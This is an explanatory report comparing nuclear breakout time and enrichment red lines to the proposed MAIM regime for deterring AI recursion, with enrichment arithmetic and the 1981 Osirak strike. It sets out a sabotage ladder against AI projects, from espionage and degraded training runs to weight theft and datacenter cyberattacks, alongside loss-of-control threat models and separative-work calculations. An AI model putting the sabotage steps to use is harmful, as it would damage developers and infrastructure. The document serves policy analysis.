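# Nuclear breakout time and enrichment red lines as precedents for deterring AI recursion

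## The proposed red line on AI recursion and why nuclear cases are cited

Nuclear breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the work of building a usable weapon. Governments use it to judge how close another state is to a bomb. They have sometimes paired it with a red line, which is a stated limit, such as a maximum enrichment level for uranium, backed by a threat of punishment or attack. Since 2025 some strategists have proposed a similar red line for artificial intelligence (AI). States would deter one another from handing AI research entirely to AI systems by threatening to sabotage any project that tried.

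*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks has since put more weight on a comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which changes which nuclear history is most relevant to the proposal.

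### What counts as a recursion

The proposed line concerns an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and colleagues define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from the present practice of human researchers using AI as an aid. In their hypothetical, a developer builds one AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times the pace of a human, then copies it 10,000 times. The copies would do the work of a million researchers working around the clock, yet Hendrycks and colleagues assume an overall speedup of only ten times, enough to fit a decade of AI development into a year. They do not explain the gap, but one likely reason is that experiments need chips and running time, which extra researchers do not supply.

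The idea of AI recursion is older than the term. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good warned that a machine able to redesign itself might set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers spoke of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Hendrycks and colleagues prefer their own term because they picture a population of AIs designing the next generation, whereas RSI suggests a single program editing its own code. Politicians and campaigners mostly say RSI and mean roughly the same thing.

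Because of the word "fully", this definition of recursion excludes a laboratory where AI systems write nearly all the code but a few people still choose the experiments. The laboratory would meet the definition if those people stopped choosing, but the change might be hard to see from outside.

### The argument for sabotage

The case for MAIM starts from the idea that a rival government has reason to fear another state's AI recursion even without knowing whether the developers will keep control of it. If they lose control, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the likely result of a recursion at full speed, everyone is in danger, including the rival. If they keep control, the state that owns the project might gain superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and with it what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly" on power. AI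 scientists might then find a way to locate every missile submarine, or build a missile defence that works, which would leave the rival's nuclear deterrent worth little.

That reasoning assumes that a recursion would produce something so powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements might not be explosive, but argue that even a slower recursion could put one state far enough ahead to dominate the rest. This claim is weaker, since a government that expected only to fall behind would have less reason to risk attacking.

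The next step is that sabotage is feasible. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions as an escalation ladder, from the least violent to the most:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff, devices and internal messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often, and stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).
3. Overt cyberattacks on datacenters or the power plants that feed them.
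4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which the authors think will probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower rungs, spying and sabotage, look cheaper than defence. The authors write that an agency can spy on most AI companies with only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone, and that a sabotaged training run may not look like an attack, because training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong. They estimate that building a large datacenter deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A rival could also strike during construction.

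Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government has little reason to begin an AI project if it expects rivals to disable it before completion. They call this the "default" situation between AI powers, which requires no treaty, only a shared recognition of how vulnerable each side is. To keep it stable, they say, each side should know in advance what the other will do at each stage of escalation. Datacenters should be far from cities, and states should use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a datacenter that only runs a consumer chatbot.

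Their conclusion anticipates a slow recursion supervised by several states, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits, so they are not asking for a permanent ban. They want to deter a fast recursion that one state runs for its own advantage. The nuclear parallel is close here, because most disputes over enrichment have also been about who may do it, how much and under whose supervision.

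Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the offender afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the offender that the attempt will fail. MAD is the purest form of punishment, since neither side could stop the other's missiles. MAIM is mostly denial, because the saboteur aims to make the project fail. Only the top rung of its escalation ladder, which includes threats against unrelated assets, amounts to punishment. Critics of MAIM have pressed a known weakness of denial, which is that a state that tries and fails may end up no worse off than one that never tried, apart from the money it spent.

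### From mutual destruction to Iran

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares the standoff over AI mainly to mutual assured destruction (MAD) and takes a practical lesson from it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a side that could shield itself might be tempted to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues argue by analogy that states should agree not to fortify their datacenters. They also cite nuclear episodes in which the aim was to stop a rival from acquiring a capability or building on one, rather than to retaliate for a nuclear attack. They compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's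 nuclear programme.

Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) made this second group of cases the main comparison. It was a response to critics who had argued that MAIM lacked features of MAD. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, for instance, had objected that a state could not be sure of retaliating for an attack on its AI project, or even of identifying the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM requires neither, because MAD is built on retaliation whereas MAIM is "AI preemption, analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The United States had attacked three Iranian nuclear sites that June. Hendrycks and Khoja now described the parallel with MAD as "pedagogical".

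The reply addresses those two objections, but it also changes which evidence is relevant. Supporters of MAD can cite decades without a nuclear war, but under the newer comparison, supporters of MAIM have to rely on what happened when states set red lines for other states' nuclear programmes and tried to enforce them.

Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, so it doesn't need to estimate how close the enemy is to having a weapon. A state that wants to stop a weapon from being built must act on a sign it can observe while the weapon is unfinished. It must also estimate how long the other side would need to get from that sign to the weapon, and whether detection, argument and preparation would leave enough of that time for a response. In the nuclear field, enrichment limits provide the sign, and breakout estimates are used to judge the time left. A red line on AI recursion would need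 an equivalent of each, and the length of an AI breakout is already disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, while one of their critics expects days to weeks.

A preemptive attack usually means a strike against an enemy that is about to attack, such as an army massing on the border, while a preventive attack removes a capability that might become dangerous later. International lawyers are much more willing to accept preemptive attacks as self-defence. A strike on an enrichment plant or a datacenter is normally preventive, and *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "preventive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja can call it preemption only because they regard a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to survival. A government whose datacenter had been attacked would be unlikely to accept that a system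 still in development posed an imminent threat.

### Uranium, plutonium and the inspectors

The nuclear cases fall into two families, because there are two practical routes to the explosive material in a bomb.

Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, today usually by spinning uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges. Fuel for most power reactors is enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium to about 90%. The same machines can make both, so other states care about the enrichment level as well as the plant itself.

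The other route is plutonium, which scarcely occurs in nature. In a working reactor, some of the U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The operators then remove the spent fuel and chemically separate the plutonium, which is called reprocessing. Israel attacked reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, whereas the long dispute with Iran has mostly concerned centrifuges. Breakout time in its strict sense applies to the uranium route. With a reactor, a potential attacker monitors construction and worries about when the reactor will start running.

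The basic rules come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and accepts inspection of its nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the treaty as a way of keeping nuclear material from terrorists, but its obligations fall on states, which makes it more relevant to their argument about rivals than they acknowledge.

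The inspectors belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. They count nuclear material, compare it with what each government has declared, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. If the figures do not match, the agency can report the state to the United Nations Security Council, but it cannot force the state to comply.

The NPT sets no limit on enrichment. A member can enrich uranium to a high level under inspection without breaking the treaty's text, and it can withdraw on three months' notice. Enrichment red lines have therefore had to come from negotiated agreements, Security Council resolutions or the threats of a single government. AI has no such treaty or inspectorate, so a red line on recursion would lack even this support.

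### Where the line stands in December 2026

No government appears to have declared that it would sabotage or punish another state's recursion. Britain has come closest to declaring a line. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, tied the warning to recursive self-improvement. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), Burnham warned that AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human instruction, refused to let the technology cross that line unchecked, and used the words "red line". The measures he named were independent testing,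 disclosure of risks by developers, new international standards and a cabinet committee that he would chair. Britain will also put AI at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. None of this is a threat, so it is not yet a red line in the sense strategists use.

The United States and China, the two governments that MAIM chiefly concerns, have said less about recursion. At a White House summit in September, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). The two countries agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part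 in major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. That agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so a state could comply with it fully and still run a recursion.

Campaigners have been more specific. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, three civil-society groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Four days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), called for immediate pressure on AI companies.

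US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison and compare these to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Representative Ro Khanna announced a separate plan, the Human Control Over AI Act, the same month. According to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, it would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the work. In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" and called for a "skinny bill" on that subject alone in the next Congress. None of these proposals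 had become law by early December.

These proposals would all bind people and companies under American jurisdiction, and prosecutors would enforce them. For other countries, the Sanders and Casar bill relies on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, and Khanna's plan is similar. Neither includes sabotage. President Trump opposes even this milder approach. In the week the bill appeared, he told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

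The drafting of the Sanders and Casar bill shows how hard it is to place a red line for AI recursion, which lacks an agreed measure like the enrichment percentage used by centrifuge operators and inspectors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in the bill once, without a definition. The bill instead lists six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors' own press release states that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the leading laboratories have already crossed the line, though under the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy* they have not, so long as people still direct the research. *Drawing the Line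 on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson at the Institute for Security and Technology, also addresses how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

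## How nuclear breakout time is calculated

Analysts estimate breakout time by dividing the enrichment work a state still has to do by the rate at which its centrifuges can do it. The enrichment level, which inspectors can measure, is not enough on its own to calculate this time. The arithmetic is simple and requires only published figures.

Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, pointed out in 2021 that people use the word "breakout" loosely. Legally, it means abandoning the NPT's commitments. Technically, it means reaching a nuclear weapons capability before diplomacy or military action can prevent it. Most published estimates cover only the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

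### Enrichment levels and the significant quantity

The enrichment levels relevant to breakout range from 0.711% U-235 in natural uranium to about 90% in weapons-grade uranium. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67%, within the range for power-reactor fuel. Research reactors use uranium enriched to as much as 20%, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). The IAEA also uses 20% as the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Iran has enriched uranium beyond that boundary, to 60%.

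In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA classes all highly enriched uranium as "direct use material", meaning that a state could make an explosive from it without enriching it further. At 20% this is mostly theoretical, because a bomb would need an impractically large mass of uranium, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. WTOP reports that a crude weapon could use 60% material, though a bomb light enough for a missile needs about 90%. Weapon designers therefore prefer 90%, but an estimate of the time needed to reach that level may overstate the time left before a state has material for a crude weapon.

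Analysts also have to decide how much material a bomb requires. They usually use the IAEA's significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of U-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. The figure allows for processing losses and is not a critical mass. The agency uses it to plan inspections. Some analysts assume a smaller amount. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) uses 20 kg of 90% enriched uranium per weapon, which shortens a breakout estimate by more than a quarter if everything else is equal.

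### Separative work

The effort of enrichment depends on how much uranium goes through the plant and how far the operators enrich it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares a plant to a pump of fixed power, which can lift a lot of water a short way uphill or a little water much further. In the same way, one plant can make a large amount of reactor fuel or a small amount of bomb material. Separative work, counted in separative work units (SWU), measures the effort by combining the amount of uranium and the degree of enrichment.

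A plant takes in feed and puts out two streams, a product richer in U-235 and a waste stream, or "tails", that is poorer in it. Let F, P and W be the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and let f, p and w be the fraction of each that is U-235. If the plant loses nothing on the way, the total uranium and the U-235 must both balance:

F = P + W

F·f = P·p + W·w

Together these give the feed that a certain amount of product requires:

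F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

The work itself depends on a "value function", which puts a number on how thoroughly a mixture is sorted:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of U-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either one in pure form. The separative work, S, is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

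S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

MIT's class note *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) adds that separative work, S, is proportional to the energy and equipment that enrichment requires in an ideal plant, so analysts can divide S by a plant's capacity to calculate how long the enrichment would take. The separative work unit (SWU) is formally a kilogram, which confuses people because one SWU doesn't correspond to a kilogram of anything the plant produces.

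### One significant quantity, from three starting points

Take natural uranium as the feed and let the waste keep 0.3% U-235, a typical choice. Then p = 0.9, f = 0.00711, w = 0.003 and P = 27.8 kg. The balance gives 6,062 kg of feed and 6,035 kg of waste. The value function comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so

S ≈ 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 = 5,360 SWU.

This is close to the round figure of 5,000 that Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, uses in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015).

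The same formula works for feed that is already enriched, but the waste level matters more. Operators with plenty of 60% material and little time could stop stripping the waste at 20% U-235 instead of continuing to 0.3%, which halves the work but leaves a good deal of U-235 behind. The table shows the results for thorough and hasty stripping. The times assume a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year, an illustrative figure from Henderson, who thought Iran's capacity in 2021 was probably higher.

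| Feed | U-235 left in waste | Feed needed | Separative work | Time at 6,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.3% | 6,062 kg | 5,360 SWU | 326 days |
| 20% | 0.3% | 126 kg | 513 SWU | 31 days |
| 20% | 2% | 136 kg | 339 SWU | 21 days |
| 60% | 0.3% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 8 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4 days |

The last row agrees with a published estimate. In *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, Goldston (2026) calculated that Iran's whole 60% stock, enough for nine significant quantities, needed 564 SWU to reach 90%, or about 63 SWU per significant quantity. He rated a single group of 175 Iranian centrifuges at 912 SWU a year, enough to produce one significant quantity in 25 days.

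### Why the curve bends near 20%

If the waste is held at 0.3% uranium-235, the formula also gives the share of the total work a state has already done at each enrichment level.

| Enrichment level | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|
| Natural | 0% |
| 3.67% | 64% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done at low enrichment levels. Getting from natural uranium to 5% takes 71% of the work, and getting from 20% to 90% takes about a tenth.

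Most of the work comes early because enrichment only removes U-238, and most of the U-238 has to be removed to reach even 5%. Arms Control Wonk's *Bibi's Bomb* (2012) illustrates this with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them U-235. Removing 860 U-238 atoms leaves 140 atoms, and the material is 5% enriched. Removing another 105 leaves 35 atoms and brings it to 20%. Removing only 27 more leaves eight atoms, seven of them U-235, which is close to 90%. The example somewhat exaggerates how much of the work comes early, because it ignores the U-235 lost with the waste and the extra work needed to remove each later atom. Counting atoms puts a state at 5% about 87% of the way to weapons-grade uranium, while the actual figure is 71%.

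A state can do nine-tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb while making uranium that has a civilian use. The size of a plant doesn't settle its purpose either. Holdren estimates that one large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, and the same work, starting from natural uranium, would make about 27 significant quantities at 90% enrichment. If a government waits for material with no plausible peaceful purpose before it acts, only the last few per cent of the work will remain. Benjamin Netanyahu used this reasoning at the UN in 2012 when he drew his red line at the point where Iran would have done 90% of the work.

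Published percentages vary slightly. For 60% material, Holdren gives 97% and Goldston gives 99%. They use the same physics but appear to make different assumptions. Holdren assumes a 93% product and thorough stripping of the waste, while Goldston's figures are consistent with waste left at 20%.

### What the figure depends on

A breakout estimate is only as good as its inputs, and five of them matter most.

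- The stock, meaning both how much uranium a state holds and how enriched it is. By Iran Watch's reckoning, which uses the smaller 20 kg per weapon, one weapon takes about 33 kg at 60%, 101 kg at 20% or roughly 430 kg at 5%. A state that runs out of its richest material has to fall back on the next level down, and the work per bomb jumps.
- Its chemical form. Centrifuges work on a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Stock that a state has turned into oxide for reactor fuel has to go back through a conversion plant before anyone can enrich it again. In the summer of 2012 Iran's usable 20% stock shrank slightly for this reason, even as production continued.
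- The number and type of centrifuges. Heinonen rated Iran's oldest model at up to 1 SWU a year and a later one at 5. In 2015 he put breakout with 9,000 of the old machines at six to seven months from natural uranium, or three months from Iran's stock of 3.5% material.
- The waste level, which trades uranium for time.
- Setup time. Operators have to prepare the machines and bring them to steady output, which barely matters in a calculation that comes to 326 days and might double one that comes to four.

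These inputs interact, so careful analysts can publish different estimates for the same plant. Goldston estimates that producing enough uranium for one weapon from 60% stock takes 63 SWU. Lincy and Milhollin estimate 96 SWU, although they allow less uranium per weapon. They assume that the stock averages 54%, because the IAEA describes it only as "up to" 60%, and that the operators continue extracting uranium-235 until the waste contains only 1%.

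Most estimates are also theoretical minimums, because they assume that every centrifuge runs continuously at its rated output. Henderson thought that unlikely even without sabotage. When an official quotes "one week", the real time would probably be longer.

### Weaponization and delivery

Even a correct breakout estimate covers only the time needed to produce the enriched gas. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) distinguishes three things a state needs: the material, a device that makes it explode, and a means of delivery. Weaponization, which means turning the material into a usable weapon, has a separate timeline, and outsiders can measure much less of it.

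American estimates for Iran show how much the two times can differ. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the State Department thought in 2022 that Iran could make the material for one bomb in as little as a week but would need about a year for weaponization. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need "several months", without explaining his assumptions. A state can do much of the weaponization work while it enriches, so the total time can be less than the sum of the two. If they overlap fully, the total is the longer of the two.

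Policymakers use breakout time, rather than the longer time needed to build a bomb, because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, whereas weapons research can go on in small, undeclared laboratories. A State Department official made the modest claim to the Congressional Research Service that breakout is "a useful metric to help quantify" negotiating goals. The figure becomes misleading when politicians quote it as the time to a bomb.

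### Breakout and sneak-out

The calculation also assumes that a state uses the plants and material it has declared to inspectors. A state might prefer to build secret plants, which analysts call sneak-out. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014) that this is what proliferators actually do. By then, the IAEA had found six countries in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had worked in secret rather than openly diverting declared material.

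Acton concluded that American negotiators cared too much about centrifuge numbers and too little about finding hidden sites. His evidence is good, but it can also be read as showing that monitoring declared plants works. States may avoid breakout because inspectors would catch it quickly, and if so, limits on those plants still help keep that route closed. Acton accepted part of this in *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (2015), where he called limits that lengthen breakout "a good thing" while still thinking sneak-out the likelier danger.

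Analysts can run the same arithmetic for "sneak-out", or enrichment at a hidden plant, but they have to guess the inputs. Lincy and Milhollin imagine a secret site with 3,000 of Iran's second-generation centrifuges. Starting from natural uranium, it would take about four months to enrich enough for one weapon. If Iran smuggled in some of its uranium already enriched to 20% or 60%, the time would fall to days or weeks. The centrifuges would fit on a floor about twice the size of an ice hockey rink. Better centrifuges therefore shorten breakout and make sneak-out easier to hide.

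A state can also cheat more slowly, through what Heinonen calls "creep-out". It lets its stock drift a little above the agreed limit, argues about what the limit means, and waits, with no single step seeming serious enough to justify a crisis.

### The warning test

A breakout time is neither long nor short in itself. It has to exceed the time that other states need to respond:

breakout time > detection time + decision time + action time

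Detection lasts from the first forbidden step until someone notices and confirms it. Decision covers debate at the IAEA, at the Security Council and within governments. Action includes preparing and carrying out the response, such as sanctions or airstrikes. The response window is the breakout time left after detection, decision and preparation, and the response has to take effect within it. A red line on AI recursion would also have to leave enough time for a response to take effect, but the time estimates would be far less certain.

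Heinonen estimated durations for some of these terms. If Iran did not try to hide a violation, he expected inspectors to notice it within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board to need another week or two for a formal step such as referral to the Security Council. If Iran did try to hide it, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and a second round would take at least another month. He thought that would leave only three or four months to act, "an extremely short time". A dispute over whether Iran had broken the agreement could use up many more months.

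The illustrative breakout time from natural uranium is 326 days, which leaves more than seven months for decision and action even if the violation is concealed. From 20% stock, the time is 21 to 31 days, and detection and one board meeting could take up all of it. From 60% stock, the operators could finish before the inspectors had confirmed anything.

A government in that last position could not respond to a breakout in time, so it has to act earlier, in response to the size of the stockpile or the enrichment level. But that means threatening force over material that the other state may be entitled to hold, when the evidence of a decision to build a weapon is weakest. Otherwise, it has to count on weaponization taking months and on intelligence agencies detecting it, even though weaponization time is what outsiders estimate least accurately.

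The IAEA has long planned its inspections around a version of the same test. It starts with "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA puts this at seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium in compounds such as oxide, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that the state has the necessary facilities ready and has already built and tested the rest of the weapon.

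Detection should then take roughly as long as conversion. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set "timeliness detection goals" of one month for unirradiated direct-use material such as fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for direct-use material in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. It allowed longer goals where it had concluded that a country had no undeclared nuclear activities.

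The match is rough because a month is longer than one to three weeks. A state that diverted highly enriched uranium just after an inspection might, on the IAEA's worst-case assumptions, have its bomb parts before the next inspection. The one-year goal looks worse for a country with a large enrichment plant. Heinonen's three-month estimate for Iran started from 3.5% uranium, which falls in the one-year category. In practice the agency can visit more often than the goals require, and Lincy and Milhollin note that inspectors once had daily access to Iran's main enrichment plants. Still, the goals only concern detection, and the agency doesn't promise anyone time to decide or act.

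American law contains a stricter version. Before approving some transfers or reprocessing of spent fuel, officials must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the other state could turn the material into a bomb. GAO's *B-219816* (1988) examined how the executive branch applied this rule, at the request of Senator John Glenn. Between 1978 and 1996, Washington relaxed the test for certain trading partners it trusted by giving them long-term consent in advance. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes this as "systematic dismantling".

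Fast detection is also useless if no one acts on it. Before the NPT existed, the strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator who expects the gains from cheating to outweigh the consequences. The next year he posed the problem as a question, "After detection—what?", which *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) still called the fundamental question of arms control compliance. More inspectors and faster laboratories can shorten the detection term, but they cannot make anyone willing to act on the findings.

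## Iraq, 1981: the strike on the Osirak reactor

Israel timed its June 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor to come before the reactor's expected start-up. Its government believed the reactor would be running within weeks or months, and thought it could not bomb a running reactor so close to Baghdad. Israel was not working from a breakout estimate of the kind that analysts later made for Iran. Iraq had no enrichment plant, and the reactor had never run, so it had produced no plutonium.

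Advocates of preventive strikes often cite Osirak as their best case. Historians and former Iraqi scientists have since given good reason to doubt that example, though some of their evidence is weaker than it looks.

### The reactor and its safeguards

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the reactor could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold Iraq a research reactor of its Osiris class. The French called it "Osirak", combining Osiris and Iraq, and the Iraqis called it Tammuz 1. It stood at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, beside a much smaller reactor from the same contract.

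Osirak was a 70-megawatt "swimming pool" reactor, with its core in a tank of ordinary water. Scientists use such reactors to test how well materials withstand neutrons. These reactors are poor at making plutonium because few neutrons are left for U-238 to absorb.

Iraq's interest in a bomb was real. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". The reactor's intended role is less clear. The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later interviewed Iraqi scientists, and in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* she concluded that Iraq wanted Osirak to train its scientists in skills they would need if it ever obtained a better reactor, free of inspection.

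Iraq belonged to the NPT, so Osirak came under IAEA safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes arrangements that included regular inspections, automatic cameras around the core, seals on the fuel rods and French management until 1989. France could also stop the reactor by withholding fuel. American officials learned that the French had secretly taken further technical precautions, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA and U.S. diplomats warned in 1979-1980 that Israel might attack* (2021). One was to irradiate the fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle and so harder to divert. It is unknown whether France told Israel about this.

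Safeguards at Osirak had gaps. The IAEA and Iraq had not yet written the detailed inspection plan when Israel struck, so cameras were expected but not yet settled. Iraq had also kept inspectors out for a few months in late 1980, citing war damage, although some French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

### How far Iraq was from a bomb

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make varied about tenfold. Reiter collects Iraqi, French and Israeli figures, and the CIA gave two of its own in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), which considered a rebuilt Osirak. The table's last column divides 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, by each figure. This calculation assumes that nobody notices the production and that no plutonium is lost in reprocessing.

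| Estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, natural uranium in spare core positions | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a uranium "blanket" around the core | up to 10 kg | about 10 months |

The fastest method, building a blanket, was also the easiest to notice. CIA analysts strongly believed that Iraq would find it very difficult to do this without the IAEA or the French detecting it. They expected the reactor to need about six core loads of French fuel instead of three or four, and France could hardly miss the increase. Reiter adds that workers would have had to move radioactive rods in or out of the pool some 1,200 times to get enough plutonium for one weapon. That June, Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* reported that Sigvard Eklund, then head of the IAEA, said inspectors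 or French technicians would detect cheating "with very high probability".

Eklund was defending his own agency's work, and not everyone agreed. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress that the inspections would fail, though critics noted that the agency had never assigned him to Iraq. Others noted that Iraq could black out the site on the pretext of war, as it did in January 1981, and leave the cameras useless. Such tricks might have hidden a small diversion for a while, but they seem less likely to have hidden several years of extra fuel orders from the country filling them.

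The fuel itself was arguably the more pressing worry. France had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93%, which is already weapons grade, and it delivered about 12 kg in 1980. That contained roughly 11 kg of U-235, less than half a significant quantity, but later shipments might have made up the difference. France wanted Iraq to take Caramel, a French-developed substitute enriched to only 7%. Iraq refused, and France gave way because Caramel was not yet on the market. It insisted on Caramel only after the attack. Reiter thinks it might have done so anyway under François Mitterrand, who became president that May and favoured tighter nuclear exports. Nobody can check whether he is right, but the question matters because a supply of weapons-grade fuel would have made Osirak much more dangerous than its plutonium output implies.

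### The hot-reactor deadline

Before the strike, Israel had tried and failed to stop the project by other means. It pressured France to cancel the sale and leaked alarming accounts of the reactor to journalists. In April 1979 its agents set off explosives at a warehouse in La Seyne-sur-Mer, in southern France, where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Bombings and threats against French and Italian suppliers followed, and assassins killed three scientists working on the programme.

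Prime Minister Menachem Begin brought the question of a strike to his security cabinet on 14 October 1980. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a weapon and feared the political consequences of an attack. Begin overrode them. By one account, he ended the debate by vowing that there would not be another Holocaust in the twentieth century.

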